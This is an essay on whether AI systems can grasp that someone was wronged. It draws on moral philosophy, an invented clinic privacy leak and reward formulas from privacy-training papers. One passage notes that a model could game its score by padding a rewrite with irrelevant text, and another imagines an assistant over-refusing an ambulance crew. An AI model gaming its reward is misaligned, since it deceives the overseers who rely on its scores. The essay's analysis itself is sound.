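# Whether AI Systems Can Understand Wrongs as Wrongs

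## Errors, penalties and wrongs

Understanding a wrong as a wrong means grasping that someone did not get what others owed them, not merely that an act broke a rule or received a bad mark. Whether an AI system can do this depends partly on what it is to wrong a person, which moral philosophy has long studied, and partly on how such systems learn. The question matters in practice because hospitals, employers and public bodies now use AI systems to answer patients, screen applicants and handle private records, so the systems' faults affect particular people.

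Most of the systems at issue are language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text, a word or piece of a word at a time, by calculating what is likely to come next. The calculation uses a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing until its predictions fit that writing well. Then they have the model produce answers, which a person or an automatic scorer marks as better or worse, and they adjust the numbers to make well-marked answers more likely. The mark is often a single number called the reward, which training is designed to increase, and a penalty in this setting is a negative reward.

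### The clinic case

In an invented example, a clinic uses an AI assistant for its calls and letters. A patient's employer phones to ask when she will return to work, and the assistant answers that she has an appointment with the psychiatrist on Thursday. The same week, the assistant misspells her street name on a letter. The clinic's log records the first error as a privacy violation and the second as a spelling mistake, and the training process assigns −1 to each.

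The number is the same for both incidents, but the woman would describe them differently. She might say of the letter that the clinic has her address wrong and should fix it. Her complaint about the call would be something like "You told my boss that I see a psychiatrist, and that was mine to tell."

Ties of this kind turn up in real training. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for teaching models to complete a task while keeping back information that does not belong in it. Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy on which a flow of information is acceptable if it suits its context, so that a pharmacist may properly hear what an employer may not. Each training task comes with a set *A* of required keywords and a set *D* of restricted ones. An answer that lacks the prescribed formatting tags scores −1. Any other answer scores

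$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

that is, the share of required keywords it contains minus the share of restricted ones. An answer with every required keyword and no restricted one scores 1. An answer that gives away every restricted keyword and does nothing useful scores −1, exactly as much as a discreet and helpful answer with a missing tag. And an answer that does the whole job while leaking everything scores 0, which is also what a properly formatted answer scores if it contains no keyword at all. For steering behaviour these ties may do little damage. They do mean that nobody could read back from the number what had happened, or to whom.

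### Five terms

- An **error** is a departure from a target or standard, whether or not it affects anyone.
- A **penalty** is a cost attached to a piece of behaviour in order to make it less frequent.
- A **harm** is a setback to someone's interests, meaning the things in which that person has a stake.
- A **harm indicator** is a measurable sign that harm has occurred, such as a complaint, an injury code in a hospital record, or the score from a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories).
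- A **wrong** is conduct that fails to give someone what they are owed, so that this person in particular has a complaint.

The distinction between harm and wrong comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) argue that most writing on the harms of algorithms never defines harm, and that some writers who do borrow Feinberg's definition lose his distinction by making wrongfulness part of harm. On Feinberg's account, a person is harmed when they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. This definition gives awkward results in some cases. For example, a thief who steals your ticket for a train that then crashes has not harmed you. But the definition is clear enough to show that harms and wrongs can occur without each other.

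When two people sit an examination for one post, the one who comes second loses a job she wanted and had worked for. In the "Applications" chapter of *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill says that the winner of such a contest gains from the others' loss and disappointment, but that they have no legal or moral right to be spared it. He leaves society room to interfere only over the means by which the winner succeeded, so it may step in if the winner cheated. Diberardino and colleagues find that automated decisions can also harm people without wronging them. Software may justifiably select an employee for a layoff, even if losing the job hurts her badly. Software that sets a radiation dose for a cancer patient may injure the patient's body without wronging anyone, if the dose follows the evidence.

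The reverse case is a secret that someone reads and never uses. Suppose a receptionist at the clinic opens her neighbour's file out of curiosity, tells nobody and soon forgets what she read. The neighbour's life goes just as it would have, but he would still have good reason to be angry if he found out. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, uses a more elaborate example from Arthur Ripstein, in which a man enters your home with burglary keys that do not scratch the locks and naps in your bed, wearing a hairnet and hypoallergenic pajamas. He leaves everything clean, but he has still wronged you.

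These cases count against what the philosopher David Owens calls the injury hypothesis, that an act wrongs a person by going against some interest of theirs. If the hypothesis were true, every wrong would involve a harm, and a perfect detector of harm would catch every wrong, though it would also react to fair defeats. Owens explains the nap by saying that people have an interest in its being true that others wrong them by acting without their consent. Healey thinks this explains nothing, because it doesn't show how going against that interest makes a person's life worse. The same explanation would be missing if someone claimed that you wrong a stranger on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because the stranger has an "interest" in your silence.

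Healey sketches an alternative based on rules, drawing on T. M. Scanlon and Rahul Kumar. People's interests in privacy and autonomy give them grounds to reject any principle that would let strangers use their beds at will. They may therefore legitimately expect strangers to stay out, and a stranger who breaches that expectation wrongs them whether or not the particular visit harms them. One could reply that control over one's home is itself an interest, which the nap sets back. Healey has some sympathy for this reply but doubts that our conviction about the nap depends on finding such an interest. Even if the reply is right, it saves the injury hypothesis by counting a harm that no injury code or damage report would show.

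A penalty need not involve a wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) separates punishment, which condemns what the offender did, from mere penalties such as parking tickets, which an authority may use simply to deter the conduct or recover its costs. Feinberg's list of such "nonpunitive penalties", as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*, also includes demotions and failing grades. Some penalties in AI training are similar. *Need to Know* (2026) describes a model that rewrites a user's request to remove private details. The reward falls if the rewrite leaks something, and also if it runs too long. A long rewrite wrongs nobody, but the developers penalise it because the model could otherwise game its score by padding a leak-free text with irrelevant material in the hope of covering the required points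 by luck.

Some wrongs do not appear in any record. Suppose the clinic's assistant had told the employer only that the woman was getting some help with her moods. A scorer that searches for the word "psychiatrist" would find nothing. The woman never hears about the call, so she does not complain, and the employer promotes someone else without giving a reason. Designers of harm indicators know about this kind of failure. The scorer in *Need to Know* counts a leak if either the words match or the meaning is close, because either test alone would be easy to evade. Its word test requires a complete match so that harmless overlaps in common words do not count as leaks. Better indicators reduce this problem, but an indicator can also mislead when every entry in the record is accurate. Diberardino and colleagues cite a commercial algorithm that allocated extra care in a large hospital system and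 used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. The algorithm was biased against Black patients, and an accurate list of costs would not have revealed this.

### What the log leaves out

The clinic's log records the kind of fault and the output that contained it, which is what the clinic needs to make the fault rarer. It does not record that the leak wronged the woman. Brendan de Kenessey (2019) observes that if somebody stamps on your sandcastle for fun, he has not only done wrong but has wronged *you*. Philosophers call the duty he broke a directed duty, one that he owed to a particular person. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* describes that person as having a special standing. An auditor who reads the clinic's log can report the leak, but the woman is the one who has a complaint.

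In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, Michael Thompson distinguishes doing wrong from wronging someone by the form of the judgment. "X did wrong" relates one agent to a standard, while "X wronged Y" relates two agents and has the converse that Y had a claim on X. A guilty verdict has the first form because it states a property of the defendant. There is often a victim, but the law could equally protect a rare bird or an old building. "Privacy violation: −1" also has the first form, since the entry would be the same if the assistant had disclosed the clinic's own supplier prices.

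Adding a field for the woman's name may not be enough. Thompson imagines lying to a man who is prying into something that is none of his business. The liar may feel ashamed and think "I did wrong in that I lied to you", which refers to both people. But the man had no claim to the truth, and the liar's shame is about his own honesty. The man is, in Thompson's words, "the occasion, not the victim, of my fall". A log could likewise name the woman only as the person involved when a rule was broken, not as the person wronged.

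Some philosophers hold that the two-person form reduces to something simpler. On Joseph Raz's account, to have a right is to have an interest that is reason enough to place someone else under a duty. If so, a log that recorded the woman's interest as the reason for the rule might leave nothing out. Thompson does not claim to refute Raz, but he suspects that the relation between the two people is brought back in by the thought that she has this interest *and for that very reason* the other has a duty.

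Part of the structure of a wrong can be built into a reward. Thompson's leading example is a woman named Sylvia, whom it would be wrong to kill even if her organs would save five patients. What others owe her still holds however large the gains elsewhere. An ordinary reward lacks this feature because it adds gains and losses together. *PrivAct* (2026) warns that models trained on such sums can learn to accept small leaks in exchange for large improvements in helpfulness. It proposes giving a positive reward only when nothing leaks, and penalizing even slight leaks disproportionately. With an exponent of one half, for instance, a leak of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be penalized as if it were 0.2. This is much closer to how people think about Sylvia, but the same formula would protect a supplier's prices equally well, and its lowest score is again −1.

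It is also unclear who wronged the woman. An earthquake harms people but cannot wrong them, as Diberardino and colleagues note, whereas shoddy construction can be a wrong as well as a harm. The assistant may be more like the earthquake. If it cannot owe anybody anything, then the clinic wronged her by letting it handle her file, or the company that built it did. Whether or not the assistant itself wronged her, she has a complaint, and one can ask what the assistant can grasp about it.

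### Three forms of the question

The question about AI systems is therefore three separate questions: whether a system can detect signs of harm, whether it can classify an act as forbidden, and whether it can grasp that someone was wronged.

A program that flags angry letters already detects signs of harm in a limited way. But detecting harm, however accurately, is not enough to recognize wrongs, because it would flag a candidate who was upset at losing fairly and miss a receptionist who read someone's private file without causing visible harm.

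Classifying acts as forbidden comes closer to understanding wrongs, because many rules exist to prevent wrongs, and training can improve it. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) notes that language models often fail to separate what is appropriate to share from what should stay private. It reports that feedback training on about 700 artificial examples substantially reduced improper disclosures on PrivacyLens, a human-annotated test, while the models could still do their tasks. These results are evidence about behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. Two AI assistants at a clinic might both refuse to tell employers about psychiatric appointments, one because it has learned that the words "psychiatrist" and "employer" do not go together, and the other because the information is the patient's to give out. They behave identically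 until a patient asks the clinic to confirm her appointment to her employer so that she can have the afternoon off. This disclosure wrongs nobody, but only the second assistant has any basis for recognising that. Adding an exception for consent would fix this case, and perhaps a long enough list of rules would fix every case that anyone thought to try. Whether the system would then understand anything about wrongs depends on what understanding a wrong involves.

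In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Jacob Sparks reserves the term "moral judgment" for judgments *about* what is right or good. People often apply it to any machine output that matters morally, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. In chess, a good move can simply mean one that makes winning more likely, but no such substitute works for "good" in general, because one can still ask whether it is right to pursue any substitute proposed. A system does not come to ask that question just by being trained to predict human verdicts or built to maximise a fixed reward. This argument concerns what training aims at, and does not rule out a model learning more than it was scored on, particularly if it first learned from a vast amount of human writing about betrayal, apology and blame. Sparks sees no reason to think that machines capable of moral judgment are impossible, and believes the work of finding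 out how to build them has barely begun.

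## What grasping a wrong involves

Philosophers have often approached moral understanding by asking what a person lacks if she merely takes someone's word that an act is wrong. Suppose a manager tells a new receptionist at the clinic that it is wrong to tell a patient's employer what an appointment is for. The manager is trustworthy and right, so by ordinary standards the receptionist now knows that this is wrong, but she may still have no idea why. An AI system that learns from marks on its answers could be in her position or a worse one, since a mark of −1 doesn't indicate whether the fault was moral.

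### Hills and the six abilities

Alison Hills gave an influential account of this gap in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Moral understanding, for her, is understanding *why* something is right or wrong, and she explains it as a set of abilities. Let *p* be a moral claim, such as that it was wrong to tell the employer about the psychiatrist. Let *q* be the reason why *p* is true, such as that the information was the patient's to give out. On the version that Hills (2013) gives in *Moral Testimony*, someone who understands why *p* judges correctly that *p* and that *q* is the reason, and in the right circumstances can do six things:

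1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. work out *p* from *q*;
4. work out a similar conclusion, *p′*, from a similar reason, *q′*;
5. supply *q* when she has only *p*;
6. supply *q′* when she has only *p′*.

In the 2009 paper Hills held that each ability is necessary, and she suspected that together they might be sufficient.

The abilities that concern new cases matter most. In Hills's example, Mary has thought a great deal about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If Mary is right and Eleanor believes her, Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong and why. But if someone asks her about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, she has no answer. The receptionist would be in the same difficulty if her manager added "because it's the patient's to tell". She could repeat the sentence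 to the next trainee. But if the sentence is all she has, she can't tell whether it applies when a landlord phones, or when the patient's sister, who already knows about the psychiatrist, asks only whether the patient turned up.

Hills also discusses Peter, an example she takes from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter sincerely opposed sexism and racism. He could spot blatant instances and sometimes recognise a subtler one after an explanation, but he was bad at recognising the next subtle one for himself. By Hills's standard, Peter's understanding is incomplete, although his values are good and he has heard plenty of reasons.

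Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities, so she likens it to know-how. She thinks people acquire moral understanding through practice, as they learn to swim, and that testimony usually cannot pass it on. On this account, a written rule about privacy would not be enough to give a model these abilities. But training on thousands of varied cases is a kind of practice, and Hills's account does not rule out a model acquiring some of the abilities that way.

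### Sliwa's reply

Some philosophers think that Hills has added an unnecessary mental state. Riaz (2014) states this view most simply in *Moral understanding and knowledge*: to understand why an act is wrong is to know why it is wrong. Eleanor's case is a problem for this view because she seems to know why an act is wrong without understanding why. Sliwa (2017) replies in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that understanding why an act is wrong takes *enough* knowledge of why it is wrong. How much people know about something depends on which possibilities they can recognise and rule out. Mary can distinguish between crowded stalls, a bad diet, early separation from the mother and a frightening death, and she knows which of these happen. Eleanor knows only that something of the sort happens. How much knowledge is enough varies with the context, much as a drawer can be empty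 by household standards but not by those of a vacuum chamber.

Mary might not be able to make Eleanor understand just by telling her more. The philosopher Stephen Grimm, whom Sliwa quotes, points out that a person can accept every step of a proof on a friend's word and still not see why the theorem holds. Sliwa thinks such cases overestimate what sentences transmit. Suppose a doctor tells two people that their friend died of small cell carcinoma of the lung. A listener with medical training can rule out other kinds of lung cancer, but one without it cannot even consider them. In the extreme case, a listener learns that a sentence is true without learning *which* truth it expresses. A language model that had picked up "the information was hers to give out" from many similar texts could be in that position, and we could not tell from the sentence alone.

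Sliwa also argues from how people talk, since it sounds contradictory to say that Jane understands why she should give to charity but doesn't know why. Hills offers an opposing case, in which a pupil happens to get the one accurate textbook in a class full of bad ones, reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths, and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil understands why Stalin was evil but was too lucky to *know* why. In reply, Sliwa distinguishes the capacity for moral understanding from particular achievements of it. The pupil has shown the capacity by drawing the right conclusion from what he read, but it does not follow that he has achieved understanding in this instance.

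The disagreement that matters most for AI is over whether understanding a wrong requires being able to explain it. Sliwa imagines Julie, who is honest and kind and does the right thing because she responds to what matters in each situation. When asked for her reasons, she shrugs and says that it would be unkind not to help. Julie seems to lack understanding by Hills's list, but Sliwa thinks she has a great deal of it. Sliwa takes understanding to be an ability to gain moral knowledge from moral evidence, and reasoning is only one way to do that. George Orwell watched a condemned man in Burma step aside to avoid a puddle and saw, without reasoning his way there, what was wrong with cutting the man's life short. Sliwa adds that some features of a wrong, such as the shame of someone who has survived an assault, may be fully accessible only to people who have been through something similar. If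 so, a system without experiences would lack some of the evidence about some wrongs. The clinic case depends less on such experience than most, because someone who has never suffered a disclosure can still see that the appointment was the patient's to disclose.

One assistant answering the clinic's phones might write an excellent paragraph on medical privacy and then tell the landlord about the psychiatrist. Another might handle every such call correctly, including calls where the patient has agreed to the disclosure, but be unable to give any explanation beyond "that wouldn't be right". By Hills's standard, neither understands. By Sliwa's, the second might, if it is responding to the features that matter. With language models, the first assistant is the greater worry, because explanations of right and wrong are common in the text they learn from. Hills and Sliwa would both want to know how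 it handles cases unlike the ones it learned from.

### Acting for the right reasons

Understanding the wrong might take more than knowing why the disclosure is wrong. Dishaw argues in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that the usual accounts concentrate on explaining why an act is right or wrong, and need to be complemented by a grasp of how a fact supports doing one thing rather than another. A person could grasp that too and still sell the patient's records, or keep them private only because she fears losing her job.

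Hills uses Kant's two shopkeepers to separate right action from morally worthy action, which is right action done for the right reasons. Both shopkeepers give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and only the dutiful one's action has moral worth. Hills thinks a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right also falls short. His motives may be good, but he isn't responding to what makes the action right. Julia Markovits disagrees. She thinks moral advice can work like medical advice, where a patient who takes a medicine because a good doctor recommended it seems to do the right thing for a good reason. Hills replies that this makes it hard to say what the adviser has that the person following the advice lacks.

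Philosophers also dispute which reasons are the right ones. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, describes two views. On the *de dicto* view, which goes back to Kant, an action deserves moral praise when the agent does it because it is right. On the *de re* view, which has become more popular than the *de dicto* view in recent years, the agent must act on the features that *make* it right. At the clinic, a receptionist with the *de dicto* motive keeps quiet because telling the employer would be wrong, while one with the *de re* motive does so because telling would hurt the patient, or because the information belongs to the patient.

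The best-known objection to the *de dicto* motive comes from Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) sets out the argument. Smith argues from the fact that when good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motivation changes too. A libertarian whose friend convinces him that he ought to vote for the social democrats will normally become inclined to do so. Smith's opponents, called externalists, hold that moral judgements do not necessarily motivate, so they need another explanation for the change. The man's old attachment to the libertarians cannot explain it. A standing desire to do whatever is right could, but Smith thinks that someone motivated entirely by such a desire would be a moral fetishist. For example, a man who can save either his wife or a stranger might want to save his wife *only* because he judges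 it right, which would make her incidental to his motive. Smith concludes that good people care directly about what makes actions right, and that a moral judgement motivates anyone who is not being practically irrational.

Lillehammer denies that a desire to do right as such is a fetish. He describes a woman who is tired of her husband, meets someone charming at a party and for the moment doesn't care about her husband's feelings. She still judges that an affair would be wrong because of those feelings, and her desire to do what is right stops her. He also describes a father who discovers that his son is a murderer and reports him to the police, knowing that the son will be executed. It would be odd to require that a good father have a direct, underived desire to send his son to his death. In both cases a concern for rightness motivates the person when direct concern is missing or favors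 the wrong act. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, goes further and holds that moral worth requires both a concern for doing what is right and knowledge that the action is right, and that the two together are sufficient for it.

Sparks thinks one can ask of any goal whether it is right to pursue it. This question also gives the thought of rightness as such a use, since asking it lets people step back from their own motivations. An agent with a specified reward function seems unable to step back in this way from the goal of maximising that function.

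None of this helps an assistant that avoids disclosures only because they are labelled "wrong". If a technician deleted the label "privacy violation" from the clinic's system, the assistant would start telling employers about patients' psychiatrists. If the technician applied the label too widely, the assistant would refuse to tell an ambulance crew about a patient's allergy. Smith's fetishist cares whether an act really is wrong, and so would have a reason to question the label in both cases. A system might therefore keep the patient's secret from at least three different motives: to avoid acts labelled "wrong", to do what is right, or to respect or protect *her*. The philosophers disagree only about the last two.

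### Darwall's second-personal account

Wanting to spare someone pain is also different from recognising that one owes it to them. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a person standing on your foot. If you get him to see your pain as bad and want it to stop, he has a reason to move, but so does anybody else who could relieve the pain. If you instead demand that he get off your foot, he can accept the demand as valid only if he accepts that you have the authority to make it. He must then also accept that you have grounds for complaint if he stays. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, calls the reason given by such a demand second-personal, because it depends on a relation in which one person can make claims on another and hold them accountable.

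Darwall then imagines a man who never steps on anybody's feet and treats the rule against it as the weightiest reason there could be, but who denies that anyone is entitled to his compliance. The man thinks of the rule as people think of logic. Believing something that contradicts what your premises imply is a mistake, but ordinarily nobody has standing to demand that you stop. Darwall says this man respects the norm without respecting the people whose feet he avoids. An AI assistant with a perfect record on privacy could be like him. In Michael Thompson's terms, it would be able to judge that "X did wrong" but not that "X wronged Y".

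Darwall holds that claims, authority, accountability and second-personal reasons form a circle of concepts, each of which can be defined through the others. Premises that contain none of these concepts cannot establish that anyone has a claim. The assistant might therefore predict every effect of the phone call, including the lost promotion, and still miss the woman's complaint. Her claim also gives her, as an individual, the power to demand compensation or waive it, and to decide whether to forgive. Other members of the moral community may also hold a wrongdoer responsible, but they cannot exercise these powers for her.

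Penalties play a limited role in this picture. When a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups, she may remind him that she can put him in detention if he refuses. But if she is exercising authority and not just threatening him, she must suppose that he has a reason to obey even if he could escape detention. Darwall adds that it makes sense to hold people responsible only if they can see the force of the demand for themselves, at least once someone points it out. Advice is different, because "trust me, take your pills" can be good advice to someone who will never see why. It would follow that if the clinic's assistant cannot recognise the woman's authority, there is no point in her calling the assistant to account, although she can still call the clinic to account.

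*Rights and the second-person standpoint* argues that it is close to paradoxical for Darwall to claim both that addressing a demand to people gives them reasons they would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation works like this. The clinic case suggests why this might be a problem. The woman had demanded nothing before the employer phoned, and the disclosure wronged her anyway. Darwall can reply that on his account the reason depends on the *possibility* of someone's addressing it, so she need not have spoken first. In any case, one can accept that she had a claim without accepting his theory of where claims come from.

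### Five parts of grasping a wrong

Each of these accounts leaves out something that another includes. Put together, they suggest that grasping a wrong has five parts.

1. **Telling wrongs from other faults.** The assistant would have to treat the phone call as a different kind of fault from the misspelt street name, although the log scores them alike. The useful evidence comes from cases where the usual signs mislead, such as a heavy penalty for a missing formatting tag, a light one for a leak, or a candidate who is upset at losing fairly. Sliwa's account requires this part directly, since she identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong. Hills and Darwall presuppose it.

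2. **Knowing why, and carrying the reason to new cases.** This is the centre of Hills's account, and Sliwa requires it too, in the form of enough knowledge why. Pairs of cases that differ in one important fact are good evidence. The assistant's verdict should change if the patient has agreed to the disclosure, and it should stay the same if the assistant merely hints that she is "getting some help". A good explanation counts for more when it matches the pattern of verdicts. Julie's example suggests that the right pattern should count for something even when the explanation is poor.

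3. **Seeing who was wronged and what they were owed.** Darwall requires this. Hills and Sliwa do not ask for it separately, though the fact that the information was *hers* can be among the reasons a person grasps. One can look for it by asking who is in a position to give permission or to forgive. Suppose the patient's file also records what her husband told the clinic in confidence about his drinking, and she agrees to release the whole file to her employer. A system that grasped whose claims were at stake would see that her consent does not cover her husband's drinking. It would also see that the clinic's manager cannot forgive the leak on her behalf.

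4. **Treating this as a reason whether or not a penalty follows.** Darwall builds this into what it is to accept a claim, and Smith builds it into moral judgement for anyone who is not practically irrational. Hills requires something like it for moral worth, but not for understanding. Lillehammer, as an externalist, would allow that a person can judge an act wrong and not be moved. A con man may know exactly whom he is cheating and why it is wrong. On this list he has the first three parts and lacks the fourth, which seems a more accurate description than saying that he understands everything or nothing. Evidence here is harder to get. Good conduct in the absence of penalties isn't enough, because a good speller also goes on spelling correctly when nobody is marking. It would be more telling if the clinic rewarded the assistant for every caller it satisfied, and the assistant gave up the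 reward when the patient had not agreed to the disclosure but took it when she had.

5. **Responding fittingly to having done it.** For Darwall the natural expressions of guilt include acknowledging fault, apologising and making amends, and through them a wrongdoer accepts that the other person may hold her to account. Neither Hills nor Sliwa requires anything of the kind. The evidence would be a response that fits this particular wrong. The assistant would admit to the woman that it told her employer about the psychiatrist, rather than regret "any inconvenience", and would try to do something about what the employer now knows. For the street name, a correction is enough. Such evidence leaves open whether a fitting response also requires felt remorse.

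### Whether people would pass

Many people would do badly on this list. Julie cannot explain herself, Peter misses new cases, and most adults have at some point apologised just to end an argument. If the list implied that none of these people understand wrongs, we would have good reason to reject it.

That would follow only if understanding were all or nothing. Hills describes having and using moral understanding as an ideal, and grants that people who fall short of it do not have full understanding. She thinks some people should develop it by exercising the abilities they have, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Sliwa holds that a person understands better the more she knows about why an act is wrong. Waggoner's *Idealization in Moral Understanding* (2025) also says understanding deepens as a person grasps more moral reasons, but its subtitle, "Grasping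 Less but Acting Better", indicates that grasping more of them need not mean acting better. It therefore makes more sense to ask which of the five parts someone has, and to what degree, than to set a threshold for understanding.

Sliwa distinguishes a capacity from its achievements. A man who supports the death penalty because he has read false figures about deterrence may still be capable of understanding why it is wrong, if it is. Tiredness and self-interest can get in the way too. One answer, good or bad, therefore shows little about the capacity of a person or a model. People also usually fail in some respects and not others. A child who can't say what is wrong with reading a diary may know whose diary it was, and leave it alone the next time. It would be unfair to fail an AI system for a weakness that we overlook in Julie or in the child.

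If a colleague explains clearly why the phone call wronged the patient, we tend to assume that she would recognise the next case and would think twice before making such a call herself. The assumption is sometimes wrong, as the con man shows, but it rests on long experience of people, in whom these abilities usually develop together. We cannot safely assume the same of a language model, which may have learned to explain wrongs from an enormous body of text without acquiring the other abilities. Its explanation is weaker evidence of them than the colleague's, so anyone who wants to know whether a model has them must look for each one separately.

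## Why wronged people want the wrong to be understood

Suppose the clinic pays the woman for the promotion she lost and stops its assistant from discussing appointments with any employer. The payment makes up for the lost income, and the new rule makes another such call unlikely. She may still feel that the clinic has left something undone, because nobody there seems to see what was wrong with telling her boss. Philosophers have explained in more than one way why people want a wrong to be understood, and psychologists have tested a related claim, that punishing an offender satisfies people only if the offender understands what the punishment is for.

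### Strawson on resentment

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) compares someone who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you with someone who treads on it just as hard out of contempt or a wish to hurt you. The pain may be the same, but you will resent the second person in a way that you won't resent the first. Strawson infers that resentment responds to the ill will or indifference an action shows, beyond any injury it does. He counts resentment among the "reactive attitudes", which also include gratitude and forgiveness and rest on a demand that other people show us some regard. A deliberate insult may do no injury other than showing a lack of that regard.

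Strawson also argues that we stop resenting an injury if we learn that the person was pushed, or didn't know what he was doing to us, because the injury turns out to be consistent with proper regard. We still see him as someone who can owe us regard. If we excuse him because he is only a child or is severely mentally ill, we instead see him as someone to be managed, treated or trained. Strawson calls this the objective attitude. It leaves room for fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not for resentment or forgiveness. Strawson says that if you see a person wholly in this way, you can fight or negotiate with him, but you cannot quarrel or reason with him. People sometimes take this attitude toward ordinary adults too, as a matter of policy or to escape the strain of involvement, though Strawson doubts that we can normally keep it up for long.

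The clinic could take this attitude to everyone concerned, including the woman, and still compensate her for her loss, find and block the source of the disclosure, and change its rules. On Strawson's account, she would lack what people offer when they ask for forgiveness. Someone who asks for forgiveness is partly acknowledging an attitude that the other person could properly resent, and partly repudiating it for the future. To forgive is to accept the repudiation and give up the resentment. A human receptionist who had made the call could repudiate his carelessness. If the assistant made it, there may have been no attitude to repudiate except that of the people who had it handle calls.

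Strawson's account fits less well where nobody showed any disregard. A receptionist might disclose the appointment because a colleague had assured him that the woman agreed. Once she learned this, she would probably stop resenting him, but she might still want him to see that he had given away something that was hers. Hershovitz (2017), in *Treating Wrongs as Wrongs*, holds that an excused wrong is still a wrong, in the sense that it breaches someone's right, even if it does not call for condemnation.

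### Wrongs as messages

Hershovitz writes about tort law, under which people sue those who have wronged them. His main example is a case that the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1872. Alcorn had sued Mitchell for taking down his fence. Alcorn lost, and just after the court adjourned he spat in Mitchell's face. The crowd urged Mitchell to kill him. Mitchell sued instead, and the jury awarded him $2,000, which the trial court cut to $1,000. Hershovitz calculates that the $1,000 would be roughly $255,000 today, relative to the size of the economy per person. Yet Mitchell had no medical bills or lost wages.

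Hershovitz explains why the spit mattered so much by drawing on the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who thinks we resent moral injuries partly because they are also messages, something like "I count but you do not". Alcorn was rich and Mitchell was not, and the court had just believed Mitchell over him. Hershovitz suspects that Alcorn spat to reassert that he was above Mitchell. Jean Hampton takes a similar view in a passage quoted in *Justice From the Victim's Perspective* (Herman, 2005). She thinks a person who victimises another claims a higher rank that lets him use the other for his own purposes. The claim is false, and she thinks punishment corrects it by defeating the wrongdoer in a way that symbolises the two people's true relative worth.

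On this view, money may not be enough. If Alcorn had sent Mitchell a cheque but gone on looking down on him, the cheque would have paid for a clean shirt without undoing the insult. A man as rich as Alcorn could even have treated the damages as the price of spitting on people. The title of Hampton's *Correcting Harms Versus Righting Wrongs* (1992) expresses this contrast.

Pamela Hieronymi, whom Hershovitz also quotes, argues that if nobody apologises for a past wrong, punishes it or otherwise recognises it as a wrong, it stands as a claim that people may treat you like this. As Hershovitz explains her point, the main danger is that others will come to think the treatment acceptable, which would lower your standing among them even if nobody is likely to repeat it. A change of rules may therefore not be enough. The clinic might have stopped its assistant from discussing appointments only because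 calls from employers took too long. The woman would be safe from another disclosure, but nobody would have acknowledged that the first one was wrong.

Payments and rules can also express recognition of a wrong. Hershovitz thinks the jury expressed how serious the wrong was more effectively through damages than it could have in words, much as parents can show love better by making sacrifices than by declaring it. He contrasts tort with schemes such as no-fault insurance, which compensate injured people without deciding whether anyone wronged them. Supporters say these schemes serve tort's practical purposes at least as well, but Hershovitz argues that they express nothing about what a particular defendant did to a particular plaintiff.

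Secret wrongs are harder for this view to explain. The receptionist who read her neighbour's file out of curiosity was not trying to tell him anything, and hoped he would never find out. Hershovitz partly answers this by distinguishing expressing an attitude from communicating it. Communicating an attitude requires intending others to recognise it, whereas conduct can express one without that intention. The receptionist's prying might express the attitude that her neighbour's privacy doesn't matter much. It is doubtful whether this lowers his standing while nobody else knows of it. But if he found out, he would have the same reason as Mitchell to want someone to reject that attitude.

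These accounts also leave open who has to understand the wrong. Besides apology and atonement, Hieronymi lists punishment, restitution and condemnation as responses that can recognise a wrong. A jury or a community can supply these three while the wrongdoer remains unmoved. Alcorn appealed against the damages, but the verdict did not depend on his agreement. Only he could have taken the message back, and Hershovitz says a sincere apology would have dissociated him from it. The accounts therefore give a strong reason for somebody to recognise the wrong, but a weaker reason to insist that the wrongdoer does.

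### Experiments on punishment and understanding

Adam Smith thought that people who take revenge often mainly want to bring the offender back to "a more just sense of what he owes us". *What makes revenge sweet?* (Jarrett, 2011) opens with Smith's remark and reports experiments in which the psychologist Mario Gollwitzer and his colleagues tested this idea against a simpler one. Their comparative suffering hypothesis is that seeing the offender suffer satisfies victims, even if the suffering comes from bad luck. Their understanding hypothesis is that victims are satisfied only if the offender also understands why they took revenge.

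*What makes revenge sweet* (Gollwitzer and Denzler, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment in which the offender suffered either through the participant's revenge or through fate, and either did or did not show that he understood why. The experimenters gave participants a word-recognition task rather than relying on reports of how they felt. The task measured how readily aggressive words came to mind compared with other words. The idea is that words related to a goal come to mind easily until the goal is achieved, and less easily afterward. The signs of a completed goal were strongest in people who had taken revenge on an offender who then showed understanding. In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance* adds that without the offender's understanding, revenge did not make aggressive thoughts less accessible.

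Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt followed this with three experiments, which Jarrett describes. In the first, 83 students each wrote a short essay and exchanged it with a partner for marking. The partner was fictitious, and the experimenters made up an unfairly harsh mark that affected the student's payment. In some cases the partner then lost money in a lottery, and in others the student could choose to cut the partner's payment. Some students also exchanged messages with the partner. Students whose partners lost money by chance were as satisfied as those who could take revenge, which favours the comparative suffering hypothesis. But among the students who took revenge, those whose partners seemed to recognise their error tended to be more satisfied than those who received no message.

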